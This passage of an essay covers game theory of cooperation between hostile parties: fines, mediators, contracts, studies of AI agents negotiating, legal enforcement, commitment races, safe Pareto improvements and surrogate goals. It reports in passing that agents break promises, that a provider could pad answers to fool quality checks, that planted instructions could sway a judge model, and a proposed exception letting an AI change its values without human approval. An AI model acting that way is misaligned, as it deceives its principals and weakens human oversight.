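| Emacs helps with logistics | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
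| Emacs works on its booth | 9, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each club also gains half a point for every name its rival loses, but this doesn't affect its own choice. Mutual help is now the only equilibrium. Fining only a club that deserts a helper would instead create a stag hunt, where mutual refusal to help is also an equilibrium. If both clubs help to avoid the fine, the organisers never collect it.

But organisers can make mistakes. Suppose they fine every club that stays at its booth but also mistakenly fine one helper in three. At w = 0.5, the fine then has to be at least 15, and two clubs that help each other each lose an average of 5 signups to fines, which wipes out their gain from cooperating.

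If the club has to hand the names to its rival instead, a smaller penalty is enough. Each name handed over leaves a hostile club 1 + w points worse off, because it loses the name and its rival gains it. The club has to hand over more than (5 + 10w)/(1 + w) names, which is 5 at w = 0, 6.7 at w = 0.5 and 7.4 at w = 0.9. At w = 0.9, a fine would have to exceed 14. Mistaken transfers also cancel out on average, since each club sometimes gives names and sometimes receives them, so compensation works better than a fine when the judge is careless. But it gives each club a stronger reason to accuse the other falsely.

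Payments also make deals possible when one side gains too little from the other's help to help in return. When the Vi club shrank to two members, Emacs lost more by helping than it could gain from Vi's hour of logistics. But Emacs's help still brings Vi 10 signups and loses Emacs only 5. If Vi hands over 7.5 names in return, each club ends up 2.5 signups ahead, and both prefer this to mutual neglect at any w below 1. The weaker club needs something the stronger one wants, but it can use part of what the help brings in.

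A mediator in game theory is a third party to which players may hand their decision, and which acts by a rule they know in advance. It differs from a diplomat who helps people talk. Suppose the mediator sends both clubs to logistics if both delegate, and sends a club to its own booth if it is the only one to delegate. At w = 0.5 the choice is then:

| | Vi delegates | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
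| Emacs delegates | 10, 10 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| Emacs works on its booth | 7.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Delegating is never worse for a club than going to its booth, and it is better if the other club delegates too. The mediator doesn't punish anyone and needs no power over a club that stays away. Greater hostility doesn't make the mediator's job harder as long as w is below 1, whereas a fine has to grow with w. But mutual neglect remains an equilibrium, because a club gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

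### What language models do with these arrangements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) compared such arrangements among AI agents in four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5, and each could gain by undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players could each put one unit into a pot, which grew by half before they split it evenly.

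The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without reasoning. The prompts instructed each model to maximise its own points and used neutral labels for the moves, so that a model would be less likely to recognise a textbook game. Every model played every other, three times in each combination, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

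The agents wrote the rules for mediation and contracts themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal. A contract specified payments between players that depended on their moves, and it took effect only if everyone accepted it. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

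| Arrangement | Average payoff | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the recent models defected almost every time, even those that answered without reasoning first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. With an arrangement, models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and by what they expected the others to do. They seem to have cooperated out of self-interest, so the results don't depend on the models being kind.

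The last column comes from a simulated population in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns most against the current mix. With no arrangement, cooperators die out and payoffs fall. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the agents that fail to use the arrangement die out instead. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It scored only 0.24 under mediation and died out in the simulation.

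In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. The folk theorem for repetition and reputation extends to mediators and contracts, and the proof shows how each can achieve any outcome that everyone prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. The mediator carries out that outcome if all players delegate to it, and otherwise plays the old equilibrium for those who did. The contract entitles each player who does its part to a large payment from every other player, so doing one's part is best whatever the others do. When everyone does it, the payments cancel. If another proposal wins the vote, the players return to the old equilibrium, so nobody gains by proposing or supporting something else. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract.

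The large differences in the second column therefore come from how well these models used the arrangements. The margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, and contracts' lead over mediation came almost entirely from the public goods game, where contracts scored 0.88 and mediation 0.47. With three players, someone is more likely to refuse to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often refused. In the trust game, repetition did best. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, which may have less trouble with mediators.

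A high average payoff can also be unevenly divided. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points and Qwen averaged 1.78. Each player gets 1 point when nobody contributes and 1.5 when everyone cooperates fully. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's result varied widely over the three repeats, so it may not reflect a stable weakness, but it shows that an agent can sign a contract that leaves its principal worse off than no cooperation would.

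The conditions also favoured the contracts. Enforcement was free and never failed, every move was visible, and the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. None of them disapproved of another's aims. Using payments between players also means assuming that what one gives up is worth as much to the other, which isn't true of an heirloom or a sacred value. Promises of payment have to be part of an agreement between the players. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who can each bind themselves to payments separately don't reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

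### Contracts in code and in plain language

The contracts in *CoopEval* only had to specify a payment for each move. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a task closer to a real project. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and stepping onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing.

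In the main version, players can't swap chips. They can only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later steps, and they can break those promises. A player who has already crossed has no reason to spend chips on the other, which is the same problem Hume's farmers had. The smaller of two Qwen models broke 94% of such promises when it played against itself, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%.

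Before moving, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract. In a coded contract, they agreed who would pay for which squares, a judge model turned the terms into a structured list, and a program carried out the transfers. In a plain-language contract, the judge model instead reread the whole negotiation at every step and decided whether the agreement covered that step. In a points contract, each player promised the other a share of the points for finishing.

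On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and, surprisingly, only 46% with plain-language contracts. The judge doesn't appear to have caused this, since only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved were mistakes, although the paper doesn't count moves it wrongly refused. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares a game, but the two players together needed 4. They had to fill the gap with further promises, and they made about half as many under plain-language contracts as under coded ones. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract 94% of the time under plain-language contracts and 74% under coded ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too much on the plain-language agreement. A likely reason is that missing squares are easier to notice in a list than in a friendly conversation that ends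 in "agree".

On unequal boards, only one player could finish alone. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Both players did better than they could have alone in only 6% of these games. A stronger party that understood this would have little reason to sign unless the terms compensated it. Points contracts allowed such compensation, but both players benefited in only 10% of games with them.

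Most of these results come from a single run on each board, with a model playing against a copy of itself. The main findings held when GPT-4.1 was run five times on each board. Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models, on boards where each player needed the other. When Qwen moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it kept 6 promises and broke 96, and averaged 51.5 points to GPT-4.1's 3.2. With coded contracts, which neither model could break, both scored higher, with Qwen averaging 65.2 points and GPT-4.1 averaging 48.5.

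Contracts were less useful between agents that mostly kept their word. GPT-4.1 and Haiku together scored about 132 of a possible 140 points without a contract and about 120 with a coded one. When players could swap chips on the spot, pairs that needed each other earned 93% of the maximum without a contract. Enforcement is most valuable when one side has to act first and can't trust the other to do its part, as in many dealings between people who reject each other's aims.

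### What the contract leaves out

Few agreements can list everything that might happen. If Emacs promises Vi an hour of logistics, Emacs could spend that hour putting up signs that lead visitors to its own booth. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves open what the parties must do in some cases, and much of their work on incomplete contracts is about who should decide in those cases.

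What happens in cases the contract doesn't cover affects whether it is worth signing. Suppose it doesn't cover a share g of fairs. If Emacs may do as it likes at those fairs, it goes to its own booth while Vi helps, and at w = 0.5 Vi averages 10 − 12.5g, which is worse than no contract once g is above 20%. If both clubs may return to their own booths, Vi averages 10 − 2.5g, which is better than no contract as long as the contract covers some fairs. Parties who distrust each other should therefore agree that neither owes anything in a case the contract doesn't cover. This works only if they discover the gap before either has acted. If Vi has already put up the tables, releasing both sides rewards Emacs, so Vi needs a right to be paid for its hour of work.

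Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), compare the problem of incomplete contracts with that of giving an AI system its goals. An employer who pays a worker to carry boxes across a room doesn't have to mention the vase in the way. The worker knows not to break it, because law and custom fill the gaps in what the employer asked for. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes lacks that background. Parties with conflicting values have some of the same difficulty. A fur trader and an animal-rights group can't leave "humane treatment" undefined in a contract, as two fur traders could, because they don't share the trade's understanding of the term.

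Writing a contract in code removes the ambiguity, but the contract can still fail to cover some cases. Wyse and colleagues warn that coded contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome. A judge can handle unforeseen cases, but each side then has to trust the judge's discretion. Parties could combine the two by coding the actions that are easy to list and leaving a few named questions to a judge.

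### Who drafts and who judges

In most of the *CoopEval* games, at least one proposal got every player's vote 70% to 90% of the time, so one good draft was often enough. Weaker agents could therefore benefit from a contract they couldn't have written, provided they could tell that it was good for them.

A drafter can also use its position to take a larger share. In CT-Bench, the red player always opened the negotiations, and in points contracts it secured about 60% of the promised points even when the players' positions were equal. Coded contracts over squares were close to even. On unequal boards, only one player received any points in 39% of points contracts, while about half of the contracts over squares gave both players the same number. Points are easy to divide in any proportion, but bargaining over squares requires a player to work out a new route for each offer, so the models may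 have settled for an even split.

GPT-4.1 in the stronger position gained a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's situation, and 5.1 when neither could. The weaker party to a contract therefore has reason to hide how much it depends on the other, or to insist on a standard contract that neither side wrote. Courts offer some protection afterwards, since they often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it.

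The judge in CT-Bench was the larger Qwen model, which was also one of the players. This could hardly bias a game between two copies of the same model, but it would matter in a dispute between agents from competing developers. A judge that reads the whole negotiation could also read instructions planted by the parties, like those in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament. In the coded version, both players had to approve the judge's list before it took effect, so each could catch an error or a trick, but the plain-language version had no approval step.

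Compliance is harder to judge when a contract concerns quality. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) considers a user who pays for an advanced AI model but can't see whether the provider has used a weaker one to save money. Paying by results would give the provider a reason to use the better model, but checking results is expensive and unreliable. The paper describes a payment scheme, based on data from three older models, in which the user checks only short answers, because longer ones were more likely to come from the best model. The user did 14% better than with the best simpler scheme. But a provider could learn to pad its answers, which would make length uninformative. Opponents who can't check everything could use the same approach, inspecting the cases where cheating is most likely and choosing signs that are hard to fake.

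### Whom a court can bind

The law can already enforce many agreements that AI agents make, by treating them as agreements of the people or companies behind them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

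Courts sometimes have to decide what a party knew or intended, which is difficult when software made the decision. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority decided whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. It let the trades stand. An LLM agent's offer may not come from a rule that anyone wrote, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge a court could examine.

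Holding the principal responsible deters a breach only if the principal controls the agent and has something to lose. If it takes a fine of more than 10 points to deter a breach and the principal owns only 6, the principal can lose all 6 and still gain from the breach. A deposit avoids this because the court or an escrow agent holds enough to cover the fine before anyone acts. CT-Bench used a harsher sanction, taking the entire score of any player that couldn't make a promised transfer.

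To bind an AI agent itself, a court would need something to take from it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs hold property would provide this. A court could seize the AI's account to compensate the victim, whether or not the AI cares about the money. But the threat of seizure deters the AI only if it affects the AI's choices. Until there is good evidence that it does, releasing the principal and holding only the AI liable would weaken enforcement, because companies could send out agents with empty accounts.

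Courts also have to value what the victim lost, which is easy in the two-club game. If Emacs goes to its booth after promising to help, Vi gets 10 fewer signups. An order to hand over 10 names would deter this breach at any level of hostility, because the number needed is always below 10. At w = 0.5, the order still works if the court catches only a little more than two breaches in three. But if Paul takes Victoria's donation and keeps eating meat, a court would ordinarily count only the money as her loss, and the animals can't sue for theirs.

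Victoria and Paul could write a fixed sum payable for breach into their agreement. English courts won't enforce such a sum if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. That interest doesn't have to be financial. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park although the company suffered no direct financial loss. It is uncertain whether judges would extend this to an interest in a stranger's diet, and they may decide that the parties never meant such a private promise to be legally binding. Putting the money in escrow with an organisation they both trust would be more dependable.

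### An enforcer both sides can accept

Hostile parties can tolerate very little bias in an enforcer. Suppose Emacs suspects that the mediator may secretly favour Vi by sending Emacs to logistics and Vi to its booth. Emacs still benefits from delegating if the chance of this is below 5(1 − w)/(10 + 5w), which is 50% at w = 0, 20% at w = 0.5 and about 3% at w = 0.9. Hostility also makes control of the mediator more valuable. At w = 0.5, a club that controls the mediator can get 20 instead of 10, so enemies have strong reasons to fight over who appoints the enforcer.

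An enforcer that tries to be neutral by upholding whatever the parties agreed, without judging their aims, still has to decide which losses count, what vague words mean and which agreements to refuse. This approach works fairly well for a dispute over who put up the tables. But a court that compensates Paul for lost money and ignores the suffering of animals is closer to his view of what matters than to Victoria's, whatever its judges intend. An enforcer that upholds an agreement also takes part in carrying it out. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled that state courts could not enforce private agreements that barred Black people from buying homes, because the state would then be taking part in the discrimination.

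A liberal can reply that people with different values may still prefer a shared court to no court, because each expects to need its protection. That is a good reason to accept an imperfect court, even for people who don't believe it is neutral. But the reason is weaker for a group that loses whenever a ruling depends on the judges' interpretation. Such a group will at best accept the court as a modus vivendi, and will leave when it can.

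Parties who can't find a neutral judge can each appoint an equal number of partial ones. After the hostage crisis, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in The Hague in 1981. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three. To secure payment to American claimants, Iran had to keep an account funded, starting with $1 billion of its frozen assets. In 1984 two of the Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, but the tribunal continued its work and awarded Americans more than $2 billion. The arrangement didn't require either government to think well of the other. Only Iran had to make a deposit, however, and the United States could demand it because it already held Iran's money.

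Enemies can also reduce their need for a neutral enforcer by asking it narrower questions. Clubs that disagree about almost everything can both verify whether someone from the Emacs club was at the logistics desk between ten and eleven, but they may never agree on whether Emacs made a reasonable effort. The CT-Bench judge made few mistakes when approving moves, partly because it only had to check whether the players had agreed on a particular square. Narrow questions leave more cases uncovered, so the most hostile parties may have to settle for small agreements that release both sides whenever something unexpected happens.

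## Threats and races to commit first

An agent that can bind itself to help can also bind itself to do harm. The kidnap victim in Schelling's example gave up an option so that the kidnapper could safely release him. A kidnapper can use the same method by making himself unable to back down if nobody pays. The first party to bind itself often gets better terms, so both may rush to commit first.

### Chicken

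*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each can send its army to demand the desert, or yield it and use the army only for defence. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
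| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken. Each country does best to demand if the other yields, and to yield if the other demands. There are two equilibria in which one country gets the desert, and each country prefers a different one. In a third, each demands with probability one quarter, so they go to war one time in 16 and each gets an average payoff of 0.75.

Suppose Aliceland can visibly bind itself to demand the desert. Bobbesia then gets 0 if it yields and −3 if it fights, so it yields, and Aliceland gets 2.

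If both countries have this power and each must decide whether to use it before seeing what the other has done, they fight when both bind themselves and play the original game, averaging 0.75, when neither does. A country then does better by binding itself if the chance that the other does the same is below 5/17, or about 29%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each binds itself with that probability. War breaks out about 12% of the time, up from 6% in the original game, and the average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.53, even though either country would gain from being the only one with this power.

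### Threats that change the fallback

A threat can also improve a party's terms by making the other side's fallback worse. The Nash bargaining solution divides the gains over the disagreement point, also called the threat point. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to let the parties choose that point. Each side first picks a threat that it must carry out if talks fail, and the two sides then bargain with the outcome of those threats as the disagreement point.

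Suppose the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists have 100 units of land to divide, value every unit equally, and would have 20 each without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose the ecologists could do something that would leave them 10 units worse off than having no deal, and the welfarists 30 worse off. Threatening to do it moves the disagreement point from (20, 20) to (10, −10), and the new split is 60 to 40. In this setup, a threat is worth making if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it, and it shifts the split by half the difference.

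If the welfarists have an equally harmful threat, the disagreement point becomes (−20, −20) and the split returns to 50 each. Neither side has gained, but each loses 40 more than before if talks break down. In Nash's theory talks never break down, because both sides know everything that matters and calculate correctly. Hostile parties often lack that knowledge, and their threats are easier to believe. For example, an Emacs club with w = 0.5 gains by giving up one signup to take three from Vi, so it doesn't need to bind itself to carry out the threat.

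### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who judge acts by their consequences are prone to such collisions. They give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat, because by then giving in is their best option. They also gain by making threats first, so they have a reason to bind themselves early, perhaps before they know who the other agents are or what those agents want. Kokotajlo was especially worried about AI systems that could modify themselves soon after they were built.

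More intelligence doesn't obviously help. If Bobbesia studies its rival and finds that Aliceland has already committed, Bobbesia does best to yield. Had Bobbesia committed without looking, Aliceland might have yielded instead. Some decision theorists reply that a wise agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what others had done, so nobody gains by committing first. But the best policy then depends on what the agent initially expected of others, so two very capable agents with different expectations can still make incompatible demands.

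Waiting would solve the problem if both countries did it, but one that waits while its rival commits gets 0. An agreement to wait needs inspection and enforcement like any other, and is hardest to keep when the parties can commit faster than they can check on each other. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either finds out what the other has done.

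Conditional commitments still leave each country with a reason to commit unconditionally before the other does. Aliceland could bind itself to demand the desert unless it finds that Bobbesia has bound itself too. If both countries did this, both would back down and get 1 each. But if Bobbesia knows that Aliceland will back down, it can commit unconditionally and get 2. If both commit unconditionally, they get −3 each. The choice between the two kinds of commitment therefore has the same payoffs as the original game.

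This shows that an incentive to race exists, but not that it is strong. If war were worth −30 instead of −3, each country would commit blindly only about 3% of the time. The danger is greatest when each side underestimates how likely the other is to commit, as it may if it thinks the other's claim is absurd.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a way to make a collision less destructive without first settling who should get the desert. The full version of their game, the Demand Game, also lets each country go without an army and either send only its leader to demand the desert or yield it. A country with an army can invade one without, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. If neither has an army, rival demands do no harm and each country gets 1. The other payoffs are the same as in the table above.

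Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. By default both commissions will raise armies, because each country is better off with an army whatever the other does. The commissions then face the game of chicken above, and neither parliament knows how they will play it.

The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to consider only the two options without an army, and pay them as if rival demands were worth −3, the same as war. The commissions now face exactly the same numbers as before, so they should make the corresponding choices. But the countries get the real payoffs:

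| What the commissions choose | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do at least as well without armies as with them, whatever the commissions would have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, but the parliaments don't need to know these odds. Each instruction also has to depend on the other, so that if one country sends its army anyway, it meets the other's army.

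An ordinary agreement to take 1 each might fail where the Demand Game instructions succeed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that both players in a game of chicken may expect to win, in which case no fixed agreement looks good to both. Even a player who doesn't expect to win has a reason to claim that they do. The instructions leave each country's chance of getting the desert unchanged, so the countries don't have to agree on what that chance is.

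The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat and "counting coup" as historical precedents. In counting coup, a practice of Plains nations, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. These practices let the two sides still contest the outcome, but with fewer deaths.

### When the improvement is safe

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. People don't always meet the second assumption. Schelling showed that names and context can lead them to one equilibrium over another, and a commission might treat a leader's visit less seriously than an invasion even if its pay were the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, but the result then applies to fewer real disputes.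 They also note that the stakes may depend on the danger. Drivers who play chicken win admiration for risking their lives, but wouldn't if a crash were harmless.

Each country must also be able to check how the other pays its commission. Suppose Aliceland secretly pays its commission according to the real payoffs. The commission is then not penalized when both countries make demands, so it always demands. If Bobbesia's commission still demands only a quarter of the time, Aliceland averages 1.75 and Bobbesia 0.25. Bobbesia expected 0.75 with armies, so a country that can't check the other's pay scheme has good reason to keep its army.

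Even with honest instructions, a party may make bolder demands because it knows that conflict has become less damaging, much as an insured driver may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that an agent should make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. The other side then can't weaken its position by joining. But a promise based on what an agent would have done is hard to verify, as in the example of Victoria and Paul's diet.

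*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (Di Giovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds safe Pareto improvements into programs that can read each other's code. Each program first bargains as it otherwise would. If that leads to conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, they "renegotiate" to an outcome better for both. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's illustration, one agent demands half the influence over a future AI's values, while the other demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. After renegotiation, they still fight for control, but without the device.

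Di Giovanni and his co-authors give conditions under which each agent would choose such a program out of self-interest. The agents must commit independently and be able to verify exactly how each other's program would have responded to different opponents. They must also expect that an opponent who refuses to renegotiate won't bargain harder against those who are willing. The Center on Long-Term Risk questions the last assumption, since such an opponent may bargain harder against everyone who uses these programs.

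The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose the Demand Game had another peaceful option that gave Aliceland the desert whenever both leaders demanded it. Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest accepting any version the other side proposes that can't be safely improved further, since even the less favourable one is usually better than war. But if both parties insist on their favourite, they are in a new game of chicken, with less at stake. Oesterheld has also raised the more basic objection that showing an option improves on the default doesn't show that agents should choose it over every other strategy. Aliceland, for example, might prefer to commit to taking the desert.

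### Recent extensions

Two papers extend the idea to more situations. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) is about choosing which game other people will play, and shows how one game can be judged safely better than another without predicting how they will play either. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks at commitments that the parties can verify only afterwards.

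Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players write down their moves and bind themselves to act on what both have written. In their version of chicken, a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if they crash, each gets −9. The two payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash. The players agree that both will swerve whatever they have written, and that they will then make payments that leave each with the amount the written moves would have given. If both have written "dare", each pays 12, and the combined 24 goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand.

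In the equilibrium where each player dares one time in six, this right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. If the outsider pays that much and the players split it, each gains a third of a point whatever they write. They avoid the crash but still face its full penalty, so they have the same reasons to be careful as before. The outsider must have no way to influence what they write.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common and larger, but tended to make it harder to agree on which to adopt. Because the payoffs were random, these results give little indication of how often real disputes allow such schemes. The schemes are also designed for players who can transfer value without loss or limit, so they suit companies better than people in dispute over something sacred.

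### Surrogate goals

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann describes how an agent, or the person who builds it, can add a goal of preventing something otherwise unimportant, such as the creation of a platinum sphere of an exact size. Anyone who wants to extort the agent can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to harm something that matters.

Suppose an extortionist tells Victoria's AI agent that he will mistreat animals unless it hands over something worth 5. Carrying out the threat would leave him 2 worse off and Victoria 20 worse off. If the agent gives in 60% of the time, he expects to gain 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, and Victoria expects to lose 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11. Now suppose the agent has a surrogate goal, and the extortionist threatens to make the sphere instead, which would leave him only 1 worse off. If the agent is just as likely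 to give in, he expects to gain 2.6 and Victoria expects to lose only 3, so both do better.

The scheme depends on the agent taking the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it gives in to threats about spheres only 10% of the time, the extortionist expects to lose 0.4 by making one and goes back to threatening animals. The extortionist must also be able to verify the agent's goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the agent may need to adopt the surrogate goal before any other decisions about bargaining are made. Otherwise, the person who decides how firmly the agent resists threats will know that real animals are no longer at risk and will make it resist too firmly.

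Surrogate goals limit the damage from threats but don't stop extortion, and may even encourage it. If preparing a threat took 2.4 points of effort, the extortionist would not bother without the surrogate goal, because he would expect to gain only 2.2. With the surrogate goal he would expect 2.6, so he would prepare the threat, and Victoria would lose 3 instead of nothing. A surrogate goal is therefore most useful to someone who would face serious threats anyway.

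The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency, and suggests a narrow exception for when no human is available. But AI developers have reason to be cautious about this, because an AI that can decide when the exception applies is harder to control. It would be safer for people to decide on surrogate goals in advance.

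### What threats could do to compromise between values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on the long-term future, offers a hopeful account of trade between people with different moral views. For example, people who want a comfortable human civilisation could have our galaxy, while utilitarians use other galaxies to create as much wellbeing as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. But the essay argues that threats could destroy much of this gain.

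In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats that people do carry out could be worse still. Suppose 1% of all resources go into them, and a unit of resources spent on harm does 100 times as much bad as a unit spent well does good. The harm then outweighs the good, even if the other 99% is spent well. On some moral views, there is a limit to how good the future can be, and goods and bads count separately. Forethought thinks a mostly great future is unlikely on these views if people carry out even a modest number of threats, because extra good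 can't make up for the harm once the good has reached its limit. The prospects are much better on views that have such a limit but count goods and bads together, without giving bads much more weight.

Forethought doesn't estimate how many threats people would carry out, and it acknowledges that it has not studied the subject in depth. A threatener usually prefers the victim to give in, so carrying out a threat is normally a failure for both. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on such failures being fairly common, through commitment races, misjudged resolve or attempts to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Forethought also doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, because those who gain most from threatening would have to give up an advantage, and the others would need something to offer them in return.

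### Telling a threat from an offer

A law against threats would have to distinguish them from offers. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. A threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer would leave them better off if they accept. "Your money or your life" is a threat because the victim could normally expect to keep both.

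The treatment people expect can differ from the treatment they have a right to. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought the right baseline in such cases is the one the recipient prefers, which here is not being beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

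People with conflicting values often disagree about that moral baseline. Suppose a fur farmer proposes to close his farm if an animal-rights group pays him. He sees this as an offer to give up a lawful business, but the group may see it as a ransom demand for the animals.

The two sides could instead ask what the proposer would do if he had no chance of influencing the other. A farmer who would keep the farm open anyway is making an offer, while someone who buys mink only so that the group will pay him to release them is making a threat. The two sides can apply this test without agreeing on the moral status of mink, but they need to know what the proposer would otherwise have done, which he has a reason to misstate. A proposal can also be a threat by this test without being wrong. A customer who stops buying fur to change the farmer's behaviour is making a threat, but she has every right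 to shop elsewhere.

### Promises made under threat

Hobbes held that a man who promises a thief a ransom to save his own life must pay it unless the law releases him. Fear did not void the promise, in his view, because people also make peace and accept governments out of fear. Most legal systems instead let victims escape contracts they made under duress. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties likewise voids a treaty that a state obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter.

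The thief has no claim to the ransom, since he had no right to threaten the victim. But a kidnap victim like Schelling's may want his promise to bind him. If people generally keep such promises, future victims have a way out, but kidnapping also becomes more profitable. This suggests treating promises differently according to what they give the wrongdoer. A promise to hold a truce while both sides evacuate the wounded protects people and gives the aggressor little reason to attack again, whereas a promise to pay a ransom rewards the wrongdoer directly.

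Hobbes was right that fear alone doesn't cancel an agreement. If it did, no losing side could make a peace that the winner would trust. Whether the other party had a right to apply the pressure matters more. The Emacs club can hold the Vi club to a deal that Vi accepted only because Emacs would otherwise have stopped helping, but not to one that Vi accepted because Emacs threatened to burn Vi's booth.

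### Refusing to give in

Someone who expects many threats might adopt a policy of never giving in. The original threat against Victoria was worth making only if 5q > 2(1 − q), where q is the chance that she gives in, so q had to be above 2/7, or about 29%. If extortionists know that she gives in less often than that, threatening her doesn't benefit them. But once someone has made a credible threat, she loses 5 by giving in and 20 by refusing, so she has to be disposed to refuse even though giving in would lose her less.

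In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Responders often reject low offers, although they would gain by accepting. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a sense of fairness and a desire for retribution act as commitments to reject such offers, and that a reputation for resisting coercion can do the same. An agent could have a reputation both for resisting coercion and for accepting safe Pareto improvements.

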